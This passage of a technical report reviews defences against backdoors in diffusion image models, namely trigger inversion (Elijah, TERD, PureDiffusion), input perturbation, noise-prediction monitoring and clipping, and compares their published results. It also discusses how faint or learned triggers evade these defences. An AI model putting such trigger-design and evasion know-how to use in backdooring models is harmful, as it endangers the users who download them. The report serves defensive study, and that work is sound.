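The defender can also measure how much of a trigger appears in the model's output at each step by planting a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model. PureDiffusion then searches for a pattern that appears in the suspect model's output in the same amounts at randomly chosen steps. Each attempt runs the sampler from the beginning to the chosen step and traces the pattern's effect through all of those steps. This takes a lot of memory, so the 2024 version used only the first ten steps.

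Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, extended the search to 50 steps and added a second stage that compares two noises, much as TERD does. The first stage alone found patterns that produced the target 93% of the time but were an average distance of 29.8 from the true trigger. The second stage reduced the distance to 18.3 without lowering the success rate. The search took about 40 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 11 to 24 minutes for TERD on a different card.

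Truong and Le say a defender can use PureDiffusion without access to the model's weights, but the method seems to require that access. The defender has to train a copy of the model to measure the dose, and calculate gradients through the network to find the trigger. Someone who has downloaded the model can do both, but an auditor who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot.

### Results on visible triggers

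An and colleagues tested Elijah on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks and 13 samplers. They report that it detects backdoored models with close to 100% accuracy and that their removal method reduces the backdoor's effect to nearly zero with little damage to ordinary images.

Two later groups found that Elijah did much worse on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of clean models and the share of backdoored models that Elijah classified correctly. The results from Truong and Le are for the attacks' default triggers, such as a box or a small stop sign.

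| Attack | Clean passed (Mo and colleagues) | Backdoored caught (Mo and colleagues) | Clean passed (Truong and Le) | Backdoored caught (Truong and Le) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 52% | 47% | 89% |
| TrojDiff | 0% | 100% | 87% | 43% |
| VillanDiffusion | 3% | 62% | 60% | 12% |

The two groups' results differ more in the kind of error than in overall performance. Averaged over the two rates for each attack, Elijah scores 76%, 50% and 33% in the tests by Mo and colleagues, and 68%, 65% and 36% in those by Truong and Le. Random guessing would score 50%.

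Some of the trouble probably comes from Elijah's detector rather than its search for the trigger. Mo and colleagues found that the detector correctly classified every clean model in the BadDiffusion test but none in the TrojDiff test. Clean models contain no backdoor, so this difference must come from which clean models the researchers chose or how they set up the detector.

Elijah's search also seems erratic. With a warning sign as the trigger and the hat as the target, the pattern it recovered produced the hat 19% of the time in Truong and Le's 2024 paper and 78% of the time in their 2025 paper. The 19% probably comes from only 16 images, but the small sample can't explain the whole gap.

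Both groups were promoting a rival defence. Mo and colleagues report that TERD classified every clean and backdoored model correctly, but it also did worse when researchers promoting rival defences tested it. The next table shows the share of backdoored models that each defence caught in Truong and Le's 2025 tests. The difficult triggers were larger or more complex pictures, such as warning signs and a bigger stop sign.

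| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | default | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | difficult | 25% | 12% | 93% |
| TrojDiff | default | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | difficult | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | default | 12% | 89% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | difficult | 8% | 6% | 76% |

Mo and colleagues roughly agree with Truong and Le about how well TERD works on the default triggers, but they disagree about low poison rates. Mo and colleagues report perfect detection at rates down to 2%, while Truong and Le found that TERD struggled to recover a stop-sign trigger at 10%.

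As in TooBad, some of the recovered triggers are further from the true trigger than a pattern of zeros would be. A stop sign 14 pixels wide is at most about 24 from a pattern of zeros if its values lie between −1 and 1, but the 2025 paper gives distances from the true trigger of 39 for Elijah and 40 for TERD.

PureDiffusion flags a model if its recovered pattern looks unlike noise or if the images generated with that pattern are nearly identical. Truong and Le tested this rule on models with three targets and on triggers made to resemble Gaussian noise, and report an accuracy of about 98% in both cases. But for models with three targets, they report that the rule passed 98.9% of clean models, while one of its two tests alone passed only 93.2%. A rule that flags a model when either test does can't pass more clean models than one test alone, so these figures don't fit the stated rule.

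None of these experiments used a UAP-based trigger. Together, the UIBDiffusion and TooBad papers report that Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all fail on small learned triggers. Truong and Le, who wrote both PureDiffusion and TooBad, report in TooBad that their own defence fails.

### Clipping values during generation

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing the trigger. BadDiffusion (Chou et al.) proposed inference-time clipping, which forces values back into the range from −1 to 1 at each denoising step. The defender must control the sampler but doesn't need to retrain the model. Clipping largely stopped the backdoor with DDPM's own sampler and did little harm to ordinary images. In VillanDiffusion, the same group tested clipping with ODE samplers. Most of these samplers still produced the target, and the ordinary images got worse.

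The formulas given earlier suggest a reason, if the software clips the model's running estimate of the clean image:

(x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ)/√ᾱ_t

At the first sampling step, √ᾱ_t is about 0.006 with the usual noise schedule. The amount of trigger that BadDiffusion adds to the noise target leaves about half of r in the numerator of the clean-image estimate, and dividing by √ᾱ_t turns this into nearly 80 times r. Clipping limits these values to a magnitude of 1, so the sampler fails to remove the trigger, which the backdoor needs it to do. The version for ODE samplers doubles the amount added, so the trigger nearly cancels in the numerator and the estimate is close to y − r, which clipping changes much less.

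By the same calculation, a trigger value of 0.04 would add about 3 to the estimate, so with DDPM's sampler, clipping might also disrupt a faint trigger. Chou and colleagues did not test this, since UAP-based triggers for diffusion models appeared later.

### Perturbing the input

Guan, Hu and colleagues presented UFID at the AAAI conference in 2025. It makes several slightly altered copies of an input, generates an image from each and compares them. Ordinary inputs should give varied images, while a triggered input should keep producing the target. UFID needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a hosted service, but it has to generate several images for every input it checks.

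In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested UFID on Stable Diffusion models with five backdoors that respond to text prompts. Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. UFID's accuracy averaged 64.5%. It reached 91.9% on a version of VillanDiffusion that replaces the whole image, but only 50.9% on an attack that adds a small patch to an otherwise ordinary picture. The rest of the picture still varies, which hides the repeated patch.

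The backdoors in this report replace the whole image, which should suit UFID. But UFID's perturbation must leave enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, and this is less certain for a faint trigger in the starting noise. Wang and colleagues did not test UFID on UAP-based triggers, and the first version of UFID appeared in April 2024, before UIBDiffusion.

### Comparing neighbouring noise predictions

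Backdoor Sentinel, which Wang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, monitors the network's noise predictions while the network generates an image. At each step, it calculates the mean squared difference between the current prediction and the next. In the attacks they studied, triggered prompts caused sudden jumps at some steps, while ordinary prompts gave smoother sequences.

The defender first records these differences for 500 clean prompts and calculates their mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step. An input is suspicious if its difference exceeds

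μ_t + c_t·σ_t

at any monitored step. The multiplier c_t ranges from 2.5, where the differences normally vary most, to 6, where they vary least. This reduces false alarms at the later, more stable steps. The auditor needs a log of the noise predictions but not the model's weights.

Backdoor Sentinel averaged 86.1% on the five text attacks, ranging from 74.4% to 96.2%. The best other method averaged 75.1%. The clean records have to come from the same guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the image, because detection gets much worse otherwise.

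Wang and colleagues also developed a repair method that fine-tunes the model only on the steps where the jumps occurred. The method uses one suspicious prompt, which a language model expands into 100 variants, and a separate reference model that responds normally to that prompt. Across four attacks, the average ASR fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, and the FID on clean prompts hardly changed. The repair took about three minutes on one graphics card.

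All of these triggers were in the text, and one was an invisible character. Wang and colleagues did not test any trigger in the starting noise, so their results do not cover UAP-based triggers. A model with one fixed target may move towards the same picture from the first step, and its noise predictions could then change less than usual. The test flags only unusually large changes, so it might miss this kind of backdoor.

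### What someone who downloads a model can do

The most direct protection is to control the starting noise. If a user draws it with trusted software, nobody can add a trigger to it. The software must be trusted because generation code supplied with a model could add the trigger itself. A company that offers the model as a service can draw the noise on its own servers and refuse noise supplied by customers.

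Controlling the noise leaves the backdoor in the model, so it could still activate if someone later used the model in a system without that control. It also doesn't block triggers in prompts or in photographs that customers upload for editing. And if a trigger is very faint, ordinary noise may resemble it closely enough to produce the target by chance.

Because of that weakness, a user can test a model by generating many images from ordinary noise and looking for repeats. By the limit calculated earlier, a faint trigger like TooBad's, with an ASR of 99%, would produce the target in at least 8% of ordinary generations. At that rate, a hundred images would almost certainly include several copies. With a visible trigger, the target might appear only once in 20,000 images, so finding no repeats doesn't show that the model is clean.

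Mo and colleagues saw a related effect when they tested TERD on visible triggers at reduced strength. TERD caught fewer backdoored models at the lowest strengths, but the ordinary images were so badly damaged that they thought a person would easily notice.

Users can also reduce the risk by downloading the model from its original developer and comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since then, but it does not protect against a dishonest developer or an insider who tampered with the training. If the model is a modified copy of another, the user also has to trust everyone who trained an earlier version.

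Fine-tuning a downloaded model on one's own pictures does not reliably remove a backdoor. An and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the backdoors they tested.

A user with the weights can also run a trigger inversion tool. This takes minutes, whereas Mo and colleagues took 30 to 54 hours to train a CIFAR-10 model from scratch. A recovered pattern that keeps producing the same picture is strong evidence of a backdoor, and the safest response is to discard the model. A user who needs to keep it can try a removal method and then test the model again with the recovered pattern. Passing that test would not rule out another trigger that the tool missed.
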